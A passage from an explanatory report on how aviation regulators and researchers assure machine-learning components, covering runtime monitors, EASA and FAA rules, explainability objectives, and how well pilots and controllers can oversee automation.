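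The substitution works only if the networks seldom make the same mistake. If each network misses 20 signs in 1,000 and their errors are independent, both should miss the same sign about 0.4 times. If half of the missed signs are the same, both will miss ten, 25 times as many. The researchers do not report how many signs both networks missed. They argue that the errors are independent because the networks differ in design and because of how much their outputs diverged on test images from one of the simulators. That divergence shows that the networks place their boxes around signs differently, but both could still miss the same sign in fog.

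The two networks also share a possible cause of error, because their data sets follow the same requirements. If those requirements omit a condition, neither network learns it, however different their layers are.

The monitor is also fairly permissive. It accepts an answer if both networks report the same kind of sign and the overlap between their boxes, measured as the area they share divided by the total area they cover, meets a threshold of 0.32. Two boxes of equal size can be offset by half their width and still pass, because the ratio is then 0.5/1.5, or 0.33. The researchers chose the threshold to keep the system available more than 95% of the time, and did not report how many wrong answers the monitor accepts.

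Comparison also has a drawback for a system meant to warn of danger. If either network misses a stop sign, the monitor marks the output as invalid. With independent miss rates of 2%, this would happen for about 4% of signs, so the airplane needs a safe response to an invalid output as well as to a stop sign.

### A Level A argument from three properties

The GE report describes a different approach for a much more critical function. Its hypothetical system keeps an airplane aligned with the runway centreline after touchdown, possibly with no human supervising. Three cameras, on the nose and both wings, each feed a network that estimates position and heading. Conventional software combines the estimates and steers the airplane. The researchers assume failure could be catastrophic, which makes the function Level A.

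Their argument uses the *Overarching Properties*, three general claims that the FAA and NASA are considering as an alternative basis for approval:

- *Intent*: the defined behaviour is correct and complete with respect to the desired behaviour.
- *Correctness*: the implementation does what that definition requires, under foreseeable operating conditions.
- *Innocuity*: any part of the implementation that the definition does not require has no unacceptable impact.

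The method requires developers to support each claim with premises and each premise with evidence, but it does not require them to link requirements to the network's weights.

The premises for Intent are that the requirements are complete, that the development data suit the operating conditions, and that an input filter keeps unfamiliar images away from the network. A reviewer can question all of these without understanding the network's weights. For example, the only system-level requirement in the report is that the system compute the airplane's heading relative to the runway. It omits sideways position, which the networks must also estimate.

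The evidence for correctness comes mainly from testing. Paul and colleagues call for one dataset for development and a logically independent one for the final check, so that neither team can influence the other's result. Engineers must run that check twice, on the trained network and on the version installed on the target hardware. They must also process images identically at every stage. The network receives only 128 averaged blocks of pixels from each image, so a small change in the averaging could undermine every earlier test.

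Innocuity is the hardest property to show without traceability. Paul and colleagues ask the safety team to identify every way in which the component could contribute to an unacceptable outcome. For each one, a requirement on the component or on the software that uses its output must reduce the danger. If the list is complete and the requirements work, nothing harmful remains.

The researchers concede that it is hard to prove such a list complete. They say theirs is not exhaustive, and it gives two examples, distorted images unlike those in training and changes in the input over time. To deal with distortion, they require training data that cover "all known" variations except deliberate attacks. This requirement does not cover unknown variations, which are the reason for having an innocuity claim.

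The design checks for wrong estimates by comparing the three networks' outputs. If all three disagree for ten cycles in a row, the steering software must announce a failure. But if all three agree on the same wrong position, this check does not detect the error. The report specifies three cameras but, unlike the Level C sign system, does not require three different networks. All the available images come from a simulated camera on the right wing, so they do not show what the other two cameras would record.

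Paul and colleagues present the structure of an argument and do not claim to have supplied the evidence it needs. They leave open three questions that a Level A approval would need answered: how to define an unfamiliar image for the filter, how to test whether data are representative, and how to assign a failure probability to a network as one would to a sensor.

### Can performance tests find unintended behaviour?

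A critic could accept all this evidence and still object that it measures the wrong thing. A performance test finds an unintended behaviour only if it triggers that behaviour, whereas structural coverage exposed the maintenance override in the reverser logic even though no test had switched it on.

Suppose a runway detector fails badly on one approach in a million because of an unusual marking. A test of 300,000 approaches has only a 26% chance of including such a case. If it includes none and the detector doesn't fail for any other reason, engineers can correctly report a failure rate below 10⁻⁵ without knowing that the marking causes failures.

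That result is still useful because the bound of 3/n covers every kind of failure, including those nobody thought of. If a function is allowed to fail once in 100,000 hours, a rare unintended behaviour can occur without exceeding that rate. At Level C, where the standard requires only statement coverage, and Level D, where it requires none, engineers may learn more about a network from good performance evidence than from the coverage it replaces.

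The two-network design also provides some of what coverage does. If one network has learned to treat a traffic cone as a helicopter and the other has not, their disagreement will expose the fault even though nobody wrote a test for cones. Engineers can also compare the networks on unlabelled images, which are much cheaper to collect. The comparison will not reveal a mistake that both networks learned.

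The objection is much stronger at Levels A and B. Tests cannot show that failures are as rare as these levels require, so engineers need some other reason to believe that rare, harmful behaviour is absent. Formal proofs can provide one for properties that engineers know how to state, and a monitor can provide one for limits that simple software can check. Statistical evidence is also weak against an attacker, because it relies on runways being sampled at random, and an attacker would deliberately look for the one marking in a million that causes a failure.

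## What do regulators require, and what do they not yet allow?

A neural network on an aircraft must meet the same rules as any other equipment. In the United States, according to the FAA's roadmap, a system must perform its intended function and must not introduce an unacceptable hazard. A network could meet both conditions, but regulators have not settled what evidence would show that it does. Most of what they have published about AI is still a proposal, guidance or a draft.

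| Document | Status | Subject |
|---|---|---|
| Existing airworthiness rules | Binding | Any airborne system, with or without AI |
| EU AI Act, Article 108 | Binding on those who write aviation rules | Future rules for AI safety components |
| EASA's NPA 2025-07 | Proposal; comments closed in March 2026 | General specifications for trustworthy AI |
| EASA's second proposal | Still to come in September 2026 | Applying those specifications to each part of aviation |
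| EASA concept paper, Issue 2 | Guidance that EASA can use in a project | Machine learning that assists or works with people |
| EASA concept paper, Proposed Issue 3 | Draft guidance; comments closed in August 2026 | More techniques and more autonomous systems |
| FAA roadmap | Strategy | Principles for assuring AI |
| FAA issue paper | Agreement on a particular project | Evidence for one function |
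| ED-324 / ARP6983 | Draft industry standard in late October 2026 | Developing learned components up to Level C |

### How the AI Act reaches aircraft

The EU's AI Act, a general law in force since August 2024, sets requirements for "high-risk" AI systems, including AI that serves as a safety component in certain products. The requirements cover risk management, data, documentation, record-keeping, transparency, human oversight, accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. The article on transparency comes closest to explainability, because it requires that users can interpret a system's output and use it appropriately.

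Aircraft makers do not have to apply these requirements directly. Only a few of the Act's articles apply to aviation, and the European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which took effect on 27 July, keeps that arrangement. One of them, Article 108, amended the Basic Regulation, the EU's main law on aviation safety. The amendment requires the European Commission to take the high-risk requirements into account when it adopts aviation rules for AI safety components. Those rules will therefore determine what manufacturers must do to make a system's output interpretable.

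The 2026 law also narrows the term "safety component" to exclude AI that serves only non-safety purposes, such as convenience or performance optimisation, unless its failure would endanger health or safety. A program that suggests fuel-saving altitudes might be excluded, but a runway detector that guides a landing would still count as a safety component.

Another new article lets member states allow real-world tests of high-risk AI in aviation and similar sectors. A state that does so must adopt a testing framework and notify the Commission, and the developer must agree on a test plan with the authority. The tests must still comply with aviation law. They could help developers whose images so far are all simulated.

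### EASA's two proposals and its concept paper

On 10 November 2025, EASA published Notice of Proposed Amendment (NPA) 2025-07, its first proposed rules on AI. EASA describes it as detailed specifications that respond to the AI Act's requirements for high-risk AI. They apply to systems that assist people or work with them. In *Navigating the Runway*, an article from the aviation training publisher Halldale, EASA says organisations would have to define a system's operational domain and show that the training, validation and test data represent it. They would also have to set measurable performance indicators, detect deviations in service and keep traceable records.

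The specifications are general, and a second proposal is meant to link them to existing aviation regulations. The regulations listed in EASA's terms of reference include those on air taxis, aircrew, controller licensing, air traffic management, aerodromes and ground handling. When the first consultation opened, Bailey's *EASA Opens First Artificial Intelligence Consultation* reported that the second proposal would follow in 2026. In September 2026, AVweb's *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* reported that EASA had not yet responded to the comments on the first proposal or issued the second. Waller's slides for the agency, *EASA Artificial Intelligence (AI) Roadmap*, show this phase running until 2027.

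In the meantime, applicants have the concept paper, though EASA states that Issue 2, from March 2024, is not definitive guidance. The agency can still refer to it in a *certification review item*, a document that records how an applicant will deal with an unusual question in one project. The paper can therefore matter a great deal to that applicant without binding others.

Issue 2 covers only machine learning. Proposed Issue 3, which EASA released in June 2026, adds reinforcement learning. Project Bluebird and Mehmeti and colleagues used this method to train their air traffic networks. Much of learning assurance depends on labelled data, but reinforcement learning usually has none. A reward replaces the labels, and the program's own actions determine which situations it learns from. Reviewers would have to examine the reward and the simulator as closely as they examine a set of images.

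Issue 3 also adds *symbolic AI*, which draws conclusions from rules and facts that people have written down. EASA had already noticed in 2024 that some applicants were returning to such methods because of aviation's safety standards. This makes sense because a written rule can be traced to a requirement.

Finally, the draft explores what EASA calls Level 3 AI, or "advanced automation", in which the person overseeing an operation may be far away or absent. (EASA's numbered levels describe how authority is divided between people and AI, and are separate from design assurance levels A to E.)

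In its September 2026 conference paper, EASA suggests that an AI tool used on the ground may need no qualification if someone fully and independently verifies its output. If a safety-related activity relies on the output without that check, the tool should be qualified to a level that matches the risk. Under this approach, an engineer could use a language model to draft conventional flight software and then put the code through the full DO-178C process, including traceability.

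### The seven explainability objectives

Issue 2 of EASA's concept paper sets numbered objectives for explainability. EXP-01 to EXP-07 mainly concern developers, certifiers and investigators, and later objectives cover explanations for pilots and controllers.

| Objective | What the applicant should do | Example for a runway detector |
|---|---|---|
| EXP-01 | Identify who needs an explanation, apart from the end users | Developers, certifiers and investigators |
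| EXP-02 | Specify what each of them needs to understand | An investigator needs to find out why the detector missed a particular runway |
| EXP-03 | Choose and document methods that meet those needs | Heat maps for single images, concept analysis for the whole network |
| EXP-04 | Provide an indication of confidence in the output | An uncertainty for each runway corner |
| EXP-05 | Monitor whether inputs stay within the ODD | An alert in fog, if the ODD requires clear visibility |
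| EXP-06 | Monitor whether outputs stay within performance limits | An alert if the estimated position jumps 200 metres between frames |
| EXP-07 | Monitor whether confidence stays at the required level | An alert if the corner uncertainties grow too large |

Only EXP-03 calls for a method of explaining the network, and it is the hardest to satisfy convincingly. Because EASA's definition of explainability requires reliable information, a heat map that fails the sanity checks would not satisfy EXP-03. Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer, in *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification*, note that EASA expects additional safety measures to reduce the remaining risk when full insight into a model is not possible. A network that nobody can fully explain may therefore still be acceptable.

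The last four objectives are about when to rely on an output. An alert under EXP-05 could stop a crew from using the detector in fog, but it would not explain why the network performs poorly in fog. These objectives resemble run-time monitoring more than explanation, and they share monitoring's weaknesses, including false alarms and overconfident networks.

Still, it is useful to write down who needs to know what, even if no method meets every need. If the third row of the table has no good answer to the second, the applicant and EASA both learn before approval that an investigator may be unable to explain a missed runway.

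### The FAA's principles

The FAA set out seven principles in its 2024 roadmap. It wants to work within existing aviation rules wherever they are adequate, and to focus on safety, leaving wider social questions to others. It treats AI as a tool and distinguishes systems that are fixed after training from those that keep learning in operation. It plans to introduce AI incrementally, gain experience in lower-risk applications first, and use industry standards where appropriate.

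The FAA bans personifying AI because talk of an AI "copilot" blurs who is responsible. As automation takes over a pilot's tasks, the FAA says, responsibility for them shifts from the pilot to the system's designer. In the FAA's terms, AI can perform autopilot functions but cannot be a crew member or be accountable. EASA, by contrast, called its Level 2 "human-AI teaming", although its 2026 conference paper uses "cooperation or collaboration". The FAA also wants the way people and automation work together treated as an ordinary human-factors question, unless AI introduces a risk that other automation would not.

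When existing methods do not fit, the FAA and the applicant agree on new ones through an *issue paper*, much like EASA's certification review item. Bezzecchi and colleagues describe EASA's approach as "standards-first" and the FAA's as "applications-first".

In meetings with industry, the FAA has also described six characteristics for which it expects applicants to write requirements and supply evidence:

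- precision, or how closely the outputs agree with the correct answers in the data;
- behaviour, both inside and outside the ODD;
- the error to expect in use;
- the level of confidence, a statistical assessment of how good an output is;
- sensitivity, or how much the output changes when the input changes slightly;
- completeness of the data over the range of valid inputs.

All six can be measured without knowing how the network reaches an answer. They overlap with EASA's objectives on confidence and the ODD, so the two agencies would want some of the same tests.

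One of the definitions, as Bezzecchi and colleagues describe it, counts any output inside the ODD as intended behaviour and any output outside it as unintended. This is awkward for cases like Cofer's example of a collision-avoidance network that failed to turn away from an oncoming aircraft. If the encounter lay within the ODD, the failure would count as intended, even though nobody had asked for it. Tests of precision and expected error could still reveal the problem, but a rare case might not change either figure noticeably.

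The roadmap cites President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI as national context. President Trump revoked that order in January 2025, but the roadmap's principles do not depend on it because they rest on the FAA's own safety rules.

### A shared standard, still in draft

The FAA and EASA both recognise DO-178C, so a developer can use one software process in the US and Europe. A joint committee of SAE International and EUROCAE hopes to achieve the same for machine learning with a shared document, ARP6983/ED-324.

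As of August 2025, SAE International and EUROCAE planned to publish the document in June 2026. An SAE ballot had produced about 1,800 comments, and another ballot was due in March 2026. In late October 2026, the page for EUROCAE's WG-114, the European half of the committee, still listed it as a draft, with a target date of 31 December.

The draft covers the *machine learning constituent*, meaning one or more models together with the data processing they need. Engineers treat this as a single unit for assurance. A program that crops and brightens each camera image before the network receives it is part of the constituent, since a change in brightness could alter the network's output. Conventional standards still apply to the software and hardware that run the model. Before that stage, engineers have to ensure that the trained model will maintain its performance when they move it to the aircraft's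 system.

Issue 1 covers only supervised learning and models that do not adapt in service, up to Level C. The committee plans to add techniques such as reinforcement learning in Issue 2. On its page, EUROCAE describes AI as having "fundamentally non-deterministic qualities", which does not fit the frozen models in Issue 1 well.

Issue 1 also leaves out human factors and information security, for which the committee is drafting separate reports. Much of what EASA wants under explainability concerns what a pilot or controller can understand, so a developer could follow the whole standard and still need to address that.

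Neither EASA nor the FAA is fully satisfied with the draft standard. Bezzecchi and colleagues report that EASA worries the standard will come too late to support the agency's rulemaking, and wants it to apply to air traffic systems as well as aircraft. The FAA is concerned that the draft emphasises the development process over evaluation of the model that will fly. That concern is partly justified, because a team can follow every step of learning assurance and still produce a network that performs badly at night. But an evaluation depends on the quality of its test data, and reviewers have to look at the development process to find out where the data came from.

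### What stays off the aircraft for now

At first, EASA will accept only applications whose learned components contain no Level A or B items and whose models are trained offline by supervised learning. EASA says its Notice of Proposed Amendment (NPA) likewise limits criticality and bars continuous learning in safety-related systems. Developers can retrain a model on the ground, but they must introduce the new version through a controlled, documented change.

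Under these limits, EASA would not currently accept a neural network in place of the thrust reverser's written logic. The network would be Level A, because a reverser that opens in flight can be catastrophic. The GE researchers' runway alignment system is also Level A, so EASA would not accept it either, however strong the evidence. The standards committee has not agreed on guidance for Level A or B. Bezzecchi and colleagues describe the FAA's approach as incremental, starting with Level D advisory functions and expanding as confidence grows.

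A developer might try to avoid the limit by splitting a critical function into less critical parts. Dmitriev and colleagues did this with their sign recogniser, where two Level D networks and a monitor supported a Level C function. But EASA does not allow a lower assurance level simply because a learned component is part of a larger system. Under that policy, a European applicant would probably have to develop both networks to Level C, and would again face the objectives that the two-network design was meant to replace. Run-time assurance would also be less attractive if a well-assured monitor could not lower the level required of the network it monitors.

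The policy is cautious, perhaps too cautious for a geofence monitor whose logic a reviewer can fully trace. It makes more sense for two networks that may fail on the same inputs. Bezzecchi and colleagues expect EASA to revisit the restrictions as assurance techniques improve.

More autonomous systems may take much longer. Andrew Mitchell, head of training at the flight school FTE Jerez, told Halldale that EASA does not expect to approve any Level 2 system before 2035, or any non-overridable Level 3 system before 2050. But EASA has already included Level 2 in its proposed specifications, so applicants will probably have rules to work with well before 2035.

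### Explanation or safety evidence?

One argument for EASA's approach is that explanation methods sometimes expose faults that tests miss. Another is that pilots and investigators have needs that a low error rate does not meet. EASA's published objectives also let a company plan before it applies, whereas the FAA concedes that uncertainty over acceptable methods is a barrier to bringing AI to market.

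An advantage of the FAA's approach is that engineers can measure what it requires. An objective to use an explanation method could instead lead applicants to produce documents that reassure a reviewer without good reason. Starting with small projects also lets the FAA learn which evidence is useful before requiring it in a general rule. The drawback is that an agreement on one project may not help the next applicant much.

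The FAA seems right to put measured behaviour first at Levels C and D, where performance tests can plausibly support the safety target. EASA's demand for explanations is most useful when a person must decide whether to use an output, or when someone must later account for it. Measured behaviour and explanations are not yet sufficient evidence at Levels A and B.

In practice, the agencies may be closer than the comparison suggests. Bezzecchi and colleagues take the FAA's rule against personification to mean that an applicant must show that AI decisions trace to requirements and that people can understand or oversee them. Their reading may go too far, since the FAA's own explanation of the principle is mostly about responsibility. An applicant could meet the second requirement by showing that a pilot can oversee the system, without explaining the network.

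Industry's main complaint is that companies may have to certify the same network twice, once with the FAA and once with EASA. Bezzecchi and colleagues, who work for Leonardo, Airbus Helicopters and Collins Aerospace, warn that the added cost would probably deter companies from using machine learning. Their employers would benefit from a single process, but the concern is reasonable for a function as modest as suggesting an altitude. They want the two agencies to accept each other's findings under the existing US–EU safety agreement, review some early projects together, and publish more detailed issue papers for common uses.

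The European Cockpit Association, which represents pilots, told Halldale that "black box" systems are unsuitable for safety-critical uses if people cannot understand or track their inputs, processing and decision-making. It also warned against any framework that seems to give AI even limited operational authority. If "understand" means tracing the processing to a reason, this test would exclude every current neural network that finds runways in camera images. EASA is willing to accept extra safety measures in place of full insight, which is more workable, provided those measures deal with the errors nobody can explain. The association also demands that AI meet the same standards as any other system, which is easier to accept, and both regulators say much the same.

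### What has been approved?

ACAS X has a recognised standard and an FAA approval route, but its table came from a model that people specified, so it does not settle how to approve trained weights.

The clearest example of a learned component is Collins Aerospace's Recommended Cruise Level function, which suggests efficient altitudes to pilots. Its compact neural network replaces an algorithm that needs much more computation. Collins chose the function partly because it is only advisory, which puts it at Level D.

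According to Bezzecchi and colleagues, the company submitted an overview of the network and its operational design domain (ODD), an account of the data and training, and test results for accuracy and reliability. The FAA then approved an issue paper that sets out how this evidence can satisfy the rules for several types of equipment. Although the network was only a small part of the software, the FAA did not relax the normal requirements for it. The approval covers only a method of showing compliance, so a product that uses it still needs its own approval.

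None of the evidence that Bezzecchi and colleagues list explains why the network suggests one altitude rather than another. That may be acceptable here because the pilot can ignore the suggestion and engineers can compare the network with the algorithm it replaces. A network that lands an airplane using camera images would have neither safeguard.

In Europe, Bezzecchi and colleagues expected the first formal approvals by the end of 2025. CAPA's *EASA opens consultation on artificial intelligence concept paper* reports that Guillaume Soudain, EASA's AI programme manager, later said an AI system for detecting other aircraft might be certified early in 2026. EASA's September 2026 conference paper names no approved system and lists assistance to aircrew among the uses industry is still exploring.

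## What can pilots and controllers oversee?

Many proposals for AI in cockpits and control rooms rely on a person to notice when the system is wrong and step in. Their ability to do this depends on what they know, what they can see and how much time they have. Pilots have found this difficult even with automation that only follows written rules.

### Twenty pilots and an autothrottle

In the early 1990s, researchers at Ohio State University studied the flight management system, which controls an airplane's speed and path through many *modes* and can change some of them without a command from the pilot. They had 20 airline pilots fly a simulated one-hour flight from Los Angeles to San Francisco in a Boeing 737-300 trainer. Fourteen of the pilots had considerable experience on the type, and six were finishing their training for it.

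The pilots had little trouble with routine tasks such as changing the route, but did much worse with unusual ones.

| Task | Result |
|---|---|
| Abandon a takeoff at 40 knots with the autothrottle on | 4 of 20 disconnected the autothrottle at once |
| Predict the two main mode indications during takeoff | 5 of 20 named both |
| Leave the automatic approach mode | 3 of 20 knew all three ways; 7 knew none |
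| Explain the effect of losing the radio signal that guides the descent | 54% answered correctly |

In the takeoff case, the other 16 pilots said they would pull the throttles back and brake, but below 64 knots the autothrottle would push the throttles forward again. The researchers asked about this takeoff rather than simulating it. Some pilots said afterwards that they could have held the throttles back by hand, but a pilot who does not expect the throttles to move might not be holding them.

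When the descent signal failed, the only sign on the display was that some markings disappeared. Some pilots took several minutes to notice, although they were looking straight at it. Three pilots understood how the autothrottle behaves during takeoff but could not apply that knowledge to an abandoned takeoff.

Mode errors and surprises also occurred in a later full-flight simulation on the more advanced Airbus A320. Experience may not solve the problem either. In another set of test scenarios, pilots' performance was unrelated to their flying hours or experience with automation, but was related to how they thought the automation worked.

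All of this automation was deterministic, and people could state its rules. An instructor could correct the most dangerous misunderstanding in one sentence: "Below 64 knots, disconnect the autothrottle first."

### Errors that no manual can describe

Instructors cannot teach pilots every error a learned system might make. No pilot could have learned from a manual that Daedalean's detector would mistake a traffic cone for a helicopter. A manual can give the limits of the operational design domain, such as daylight and clear visibility, but it cannot list all the errors that remain within those limits because the developers do not know them all.

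Pilots could still learn some patterns from experience, such as that a camera system loses the runway in low sun. But they would have little chance to learn about rare errors. If a network makes a certain mistake once in 10,000 approaches, a pilot who flies 300 approaches a year would encounter it about once in 33 years.

What pilots learn about a network could also mislead them once it is retrained, because the new version may handle different runways badly. The Ohio State researchers had already found that differences between software versions caused trouble for crews, even though engineers could list the changes between those versions.

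### Who has the authority?

EASA sorts AI systems by how authority is divided between the system and the person using it.

| Level | What the system does | What the person must be able to do | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1A | Gathers or analyses information | Interpret it and make every decision | A display that points out nearby traffic |
| 1B | Supports a choice between options | Judge the options and choose | Suggested airports for a diversion |
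| 2A | Carries out actions under the person's direction | Cross-check every decision and intervene in any action | Setting up the airplane for landing |
| 2B | Makes some decisions and acts on them | Follow what it is doing and intervene in any action | A virtual co-pilot |
| 3A | Decides and acts with full authority | Respond to an alert and override where safety requires | One operator supervising several drones |
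| 3B | Decides and acts alone | Nothing, because nobody is overseeing it | A fully autonomous flight |

The agency has since added a Level 0 for systems that process information without interacting directly with a user. A system's level reflects the most it can do, so unlike an autopilot's mode, it stays fixed in flight.

The levels describe what a person is allowed to do, which may be more than the person can manage. At Level 2 the user must be able to override the system at any time and remains accountable for the operation. But a pilot has no reason to override an action that looks normal. The MCAS accidents showed how dangerous it is to assume that a crew will recognise a malfunction immediately.

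Even Level 1A systems can be hard to oversee. EASA expects systems at this level to change little for the user and sees no need for explanations beyond existing cockpit design rules. One of its examples is a system that improves visual detection of traffic. If that system misses an aircraft, the pilot has full authority to act, but nothing on the display indicates the error. A pilot who has come to rely on the display may also be looking out of the window less.

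At Level 3A, an operator with ten drones cannot watch them all closely, so the system has to alert the operator when it needs help. Oversight then depends on the system, or an automatic monitor, detecting the error first. *When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm* (2026), an unofficial summary of EASA's latest draft of the concept paper, describes "delegated oversight", in which an independent system monitors in place of a human. If the summary is accurate, evidence that this oversight works would have to come from testing the independent system, much as for any other monitor.

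In its September 2026 conference paper, EASA warns that placing a human "in the loop" is not enough, and suggests that authorities ask whether that person can realistically perform the expected role in both normal and abnormal operations.

### What should the explanation contain?

EASA wants operational explainability from Level 1B upwards. In Issue 2 of its concept paper, it asks developers to decide which outputs need an explanation and to present each explanation clearly. Each explanation should let the user judge whether the system's decision is appropriate.

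Suppose a system suggests diverting to airport B, although airport A is closer. (The details are invented.) EASA's list of possible contents would include:

- the goal, which is to get a sick passenger to hospital quickly;
- the circumstances the system considered, such as a strong crosswind at A;
- the trade-off, which is 12 minutes more flying in return for a safer landing;
- the source of the data, which is a weather report from 50 minutes ago.

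The last item may be the most useful, because the pilot can ask for a newer report. If the wind at A has dropped, the pilot has a reason to reject the suggestion, even without knowing anything about the network's weights. If the explanation were only "B is the best option, confidence 94%", the pilot would have nothing to check.

EASA also lists the system's usual way of reasoning and the assumptions behind its training. These are harder to supply for a neural network and would be less useful to a pilot during a flight.

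The amount of detail in an explanation should depend on the task, the situation, the user's expertise and how much the user trusts the system. Experts may need less than novices, and everyone needs less when time is short. Where the system can be customised, users should be able to set the level of detail. EASA notes that people who trust a system may accept a shorter explanation, while people who don't may ask for more. Relying on these preferences is risky, because a pilot who trusts the system too much would choose the shortest explanation and so have the least chance of noticing a mistake.

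EASA distinguishes explanations by when they are given. A system that can lower the landing gear should tell the crew before doing so, because the extra drag affects how the airplane flies. Other explanations can come during an action, afterwards, or when the user asks. EASA also counts what pilots learn in training as a "latent" explanation, because they can use it later to work out what the system is doing.

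Finally, the explanation has to be valid. EASA suggests ways to meet its objectives on content, detail and timing, but not its objective on validity. This matters because a convincing explanation may misrepresent how the network produced its output. A pilot has no practical way to check this in flight, so the developer would have to do it beforehand.

### Five seconds or eight minutes

EASA sees no need for or benefit from real-time explanations in time-critical situations. For example, a pilot has five seconds to respond to a TCAS collision advisory, often with well under a minute left before a possible collision.

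In a hypothetical encounter, two aircraft are at the same altitude, 25 seconds from passing each other, when one crew is told to descend. The other aircraft stays level, and the two need 400 feet of separation. The crew descends at 1,500 feet per minute, or 25 feet per second. Ignoring the time it takes to reach that rate, a crew that responds after five seconds descends for 20 seconds and gains 500 feet of separation.

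Now add a written explanation, and assume the pilot reads it before acting, at four words a second:

| Explanation | Response after | Separation |
|---|---|---|
| None | 5 seconds | 500 feet |
| 12 words | 8 seconds | 425 feet |
| 40 words | 15 seconds | 250 feet |

The 40-word version makes the advisory fail. Even if the pilot could read it instantly, it would help little, because the pilot usually has no time to work out whether climbing would have been better. Pilots need to decide before the flight that they will follow such advisories, and they need to know from training roughly when and why the advisories occur, but a full explanation can wait until after landing.

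A controller dealing with a planned conflict may have several minutes to act. For example, two airliners flying straight towards each other at the same altitude, 120 nautical miles apart and each at 450 knots, will meet in eight minutes. The controller can keep them 5 nautical miles apart by turning one of them about 4.8 degrees. If the controller first spends a minute studying an explanation, the necessary turn grows to about 5.5 degrees, so the delay makes almost no difference.

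The same 40 words could be valuable here. If the system proposes turning the first airplane and gives as its reason that the second must soon start its descent, the controller can compare that reason with the flight plan. The controller may also know that the second airplane's pilot has just asked to stay high, which is information the system lacks.

But the controller also has other traffic to handle in those minutes. If twelve suggestions arrive in ten minutes and each explanation takes 20 seconds, the explanations would take up four of the ten minutes. An explanation that is short enough for one conflict may be too long on a busy afternoon.

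Some cockpit uses fall in between. In SafeTeam's *Digital Assistant Implementation and Regulatory Considerations* (2025), the British and Spanish aviation authorities assess three tools from a European research project. One is a program that predicts *unstable approaches*, in which the airplane is, for example, too fast or too high. The developers trained it on airline data for the Airbus A320, and in simulator tests it uses data collected between ten and four miles from the runway. At 140 knots, a crew four miles out reaches the runway in about 1 minute 43 seconds, which is long enough to read a short message but not to investigate it.

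The tool displays a text warning but recommends no action, which the regulators regard as a limitation. Pilots in focus groups said they might not need the tool at all, because they usually recognise an unstable approach and know how to respond. It would be useful if it warned them before they could see the problem themselves, and then the cause ("tailwind increasing") would probably help more than an instruction they already know.

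### Do explanations help controllers?

Two European projects have tested explanations with air traffic controllers. MAHALO, the larger, built a machine-learning system that detects conflicts between aircraft and suggests solutions. The project studied how *transparency* and *strategic conformance* affect controllers' understanding, trust, acceptance and workload, according to its report on CORDIS, the European Commission's research database. Transparency is how well the system shows its reasons, and strategic conformance is how closely its advice matches the way the controller would solve the problem.

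The project ran simulations with 36 working controllers across two countries. In the first phase, the researchers recorded how each controller solved conflicts and used the recordings to train a personal version of the system. In the second, each controller received advice that followed their own style, the group's average style, or a calculated optimum. The advice came as a basic diagram, an enhanced diagram, or an enhanced diagram with text.

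Controllers responded more positively to advice that matched the distance they preferred to keep between aircraft. Transparency had no overall effect, although its effect varied with whether the advice matched that preference. This suggests that explaining advice does less to win acceptance than matching it to what the controller would have done anyway.

Acceptance is a doubtful measure of success, though, because advice that matches a controller's habits can be wrong, and strange advice can be better than anything the controller had considered. Yet *Transparent and Personalised AI Support in Air Traffic Control*, which sets out MAHALO's idea as a grid of four kinds of AI, calls a system with high conformance and high transparency "perfect" because it does "the right thing" and the controller understands why. It describes a system with low conformance as doing "a strange thing". A system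 trained to imitate one person may also repeat that person's mistakes, which that person is the least likely to notice.

The other project, ARTIMATION, also dealt with conflicts between aircraft at cruising altitude, but used a simpler simulation with 10 experienced controllers and 11 students. Comparing experts with students makes sense because EASA expects them to need different amounts of detail, but the groups were small. A study of this size has a good chance of detecting a difference only if it exceeds about 1.2 standard deviations, which is very large for this kind of research, so it could easily miss a modest benefit to students.

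### When the advice is wrong

The more important test is whether an explanation helps people reject bad advice. *Automation bias* is the tendency to favour a system's output even when other information contradicts it. *AI Safety and Automation Bias*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, warns that this bias erodes a user's ability to meaningfully control an AI system. SafeTeam's regulators see the same danger in a tool that forecasts the complexity of en-route traffic, especially when controllers use it repeatedly under a heavy workload.

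They suggest the NASA Task Load Index as one way to learn more about such risks. But this questionnaire measures workload, and a controller who accepts every forecast without checking might report a low workload. Giving controllers some wrong forecasts and counting how many they accept would measure the bias more directly.

In a policy statement on AI in healthcare, the Human Factors and Ergonomics Society (HFES) cites research in which people given an incorrect AI recommendation were more likely to choose wrongly than people given none. Controllers and pilots have different training from doctors, so the size of the effect may differ, but its mechanism does not seem specific to medicine.

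A tool can have this effect and still be useful on average. Suppose a controller working alone makes a poor choice in 5% of cases, and a tool is wrong in 2%. If the controller accepts all the good advice and catches half of the bad, the two together are wrong in 1% of cases. In unusual weather, the tool's error rate might rise to 20%. If the controller still catches only half of the bad advice, the two together are wrong in 10% of cases, twice as often as the controller alone. A habit of relying on the tool that was reasonable for months becomes dangerous when conditions change.

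An explanation can reduce over-reliance if it gives the person something to check, like the old weather report in the diversion example, but it may increase over-reliance if it only makes the system look thoughtful. Dettling et al. point out that automation moves people from controlling to monitoring, and that more explanations do not necessarily solve this underlying problem. People may still struggle to reconstruct the system's reasoning, yet they remain responsible for decisions they can no longer understand or influence.

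Monitoring also gives pilots and controllers less practice at doing the work themselves. Aviation professionals surveyed by EASA (2025) worried that human knowledge and abilities would decline if AI took over tasks, even partially. Their average acceptance of eight hypothetical uses of AI was 4.4 out of 7, slightly above the midpoint, and about two-thirds rejected at least one of the eight. A survey cannot show that skills will decline, but the concern is plausible. A controller who has spent years approving suggested turns may be slow to devise one when the system fails, which may well happen when traffic or weather is unusual.

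### Confidence, training and the override

SafeTeam's regulators criticise the traffic-forecasting tool because it shows no measure of uncertainty and cannot detect a gradual loss of accuracy. Showing the system's confidence may help, but a network can give a wrong output with high confidence when the input is unfamiliar.

Even an accurate confidence figure can be hard to use. If a controller receives 20 suggestions marked "90% confident", about two will be wrong, and the figure does not show which two. Linking the figure to an action would be more practical. For example, the system could withhold any suggestion whose confidence falls below a tested threshold and prompt the controller to work unaided.

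Training is better suited to limits that developers already know about. EASA wants it to include procedures for when the system leaves its operational domain or its confidence falls. Crews can rehearse these in a simulator, which is important because the Ohio State pilots sometimes knew a fact but could not use it. Training cannot cover an error that nobody has found, although it can give people practice at rejecting plausible but wrong advice.

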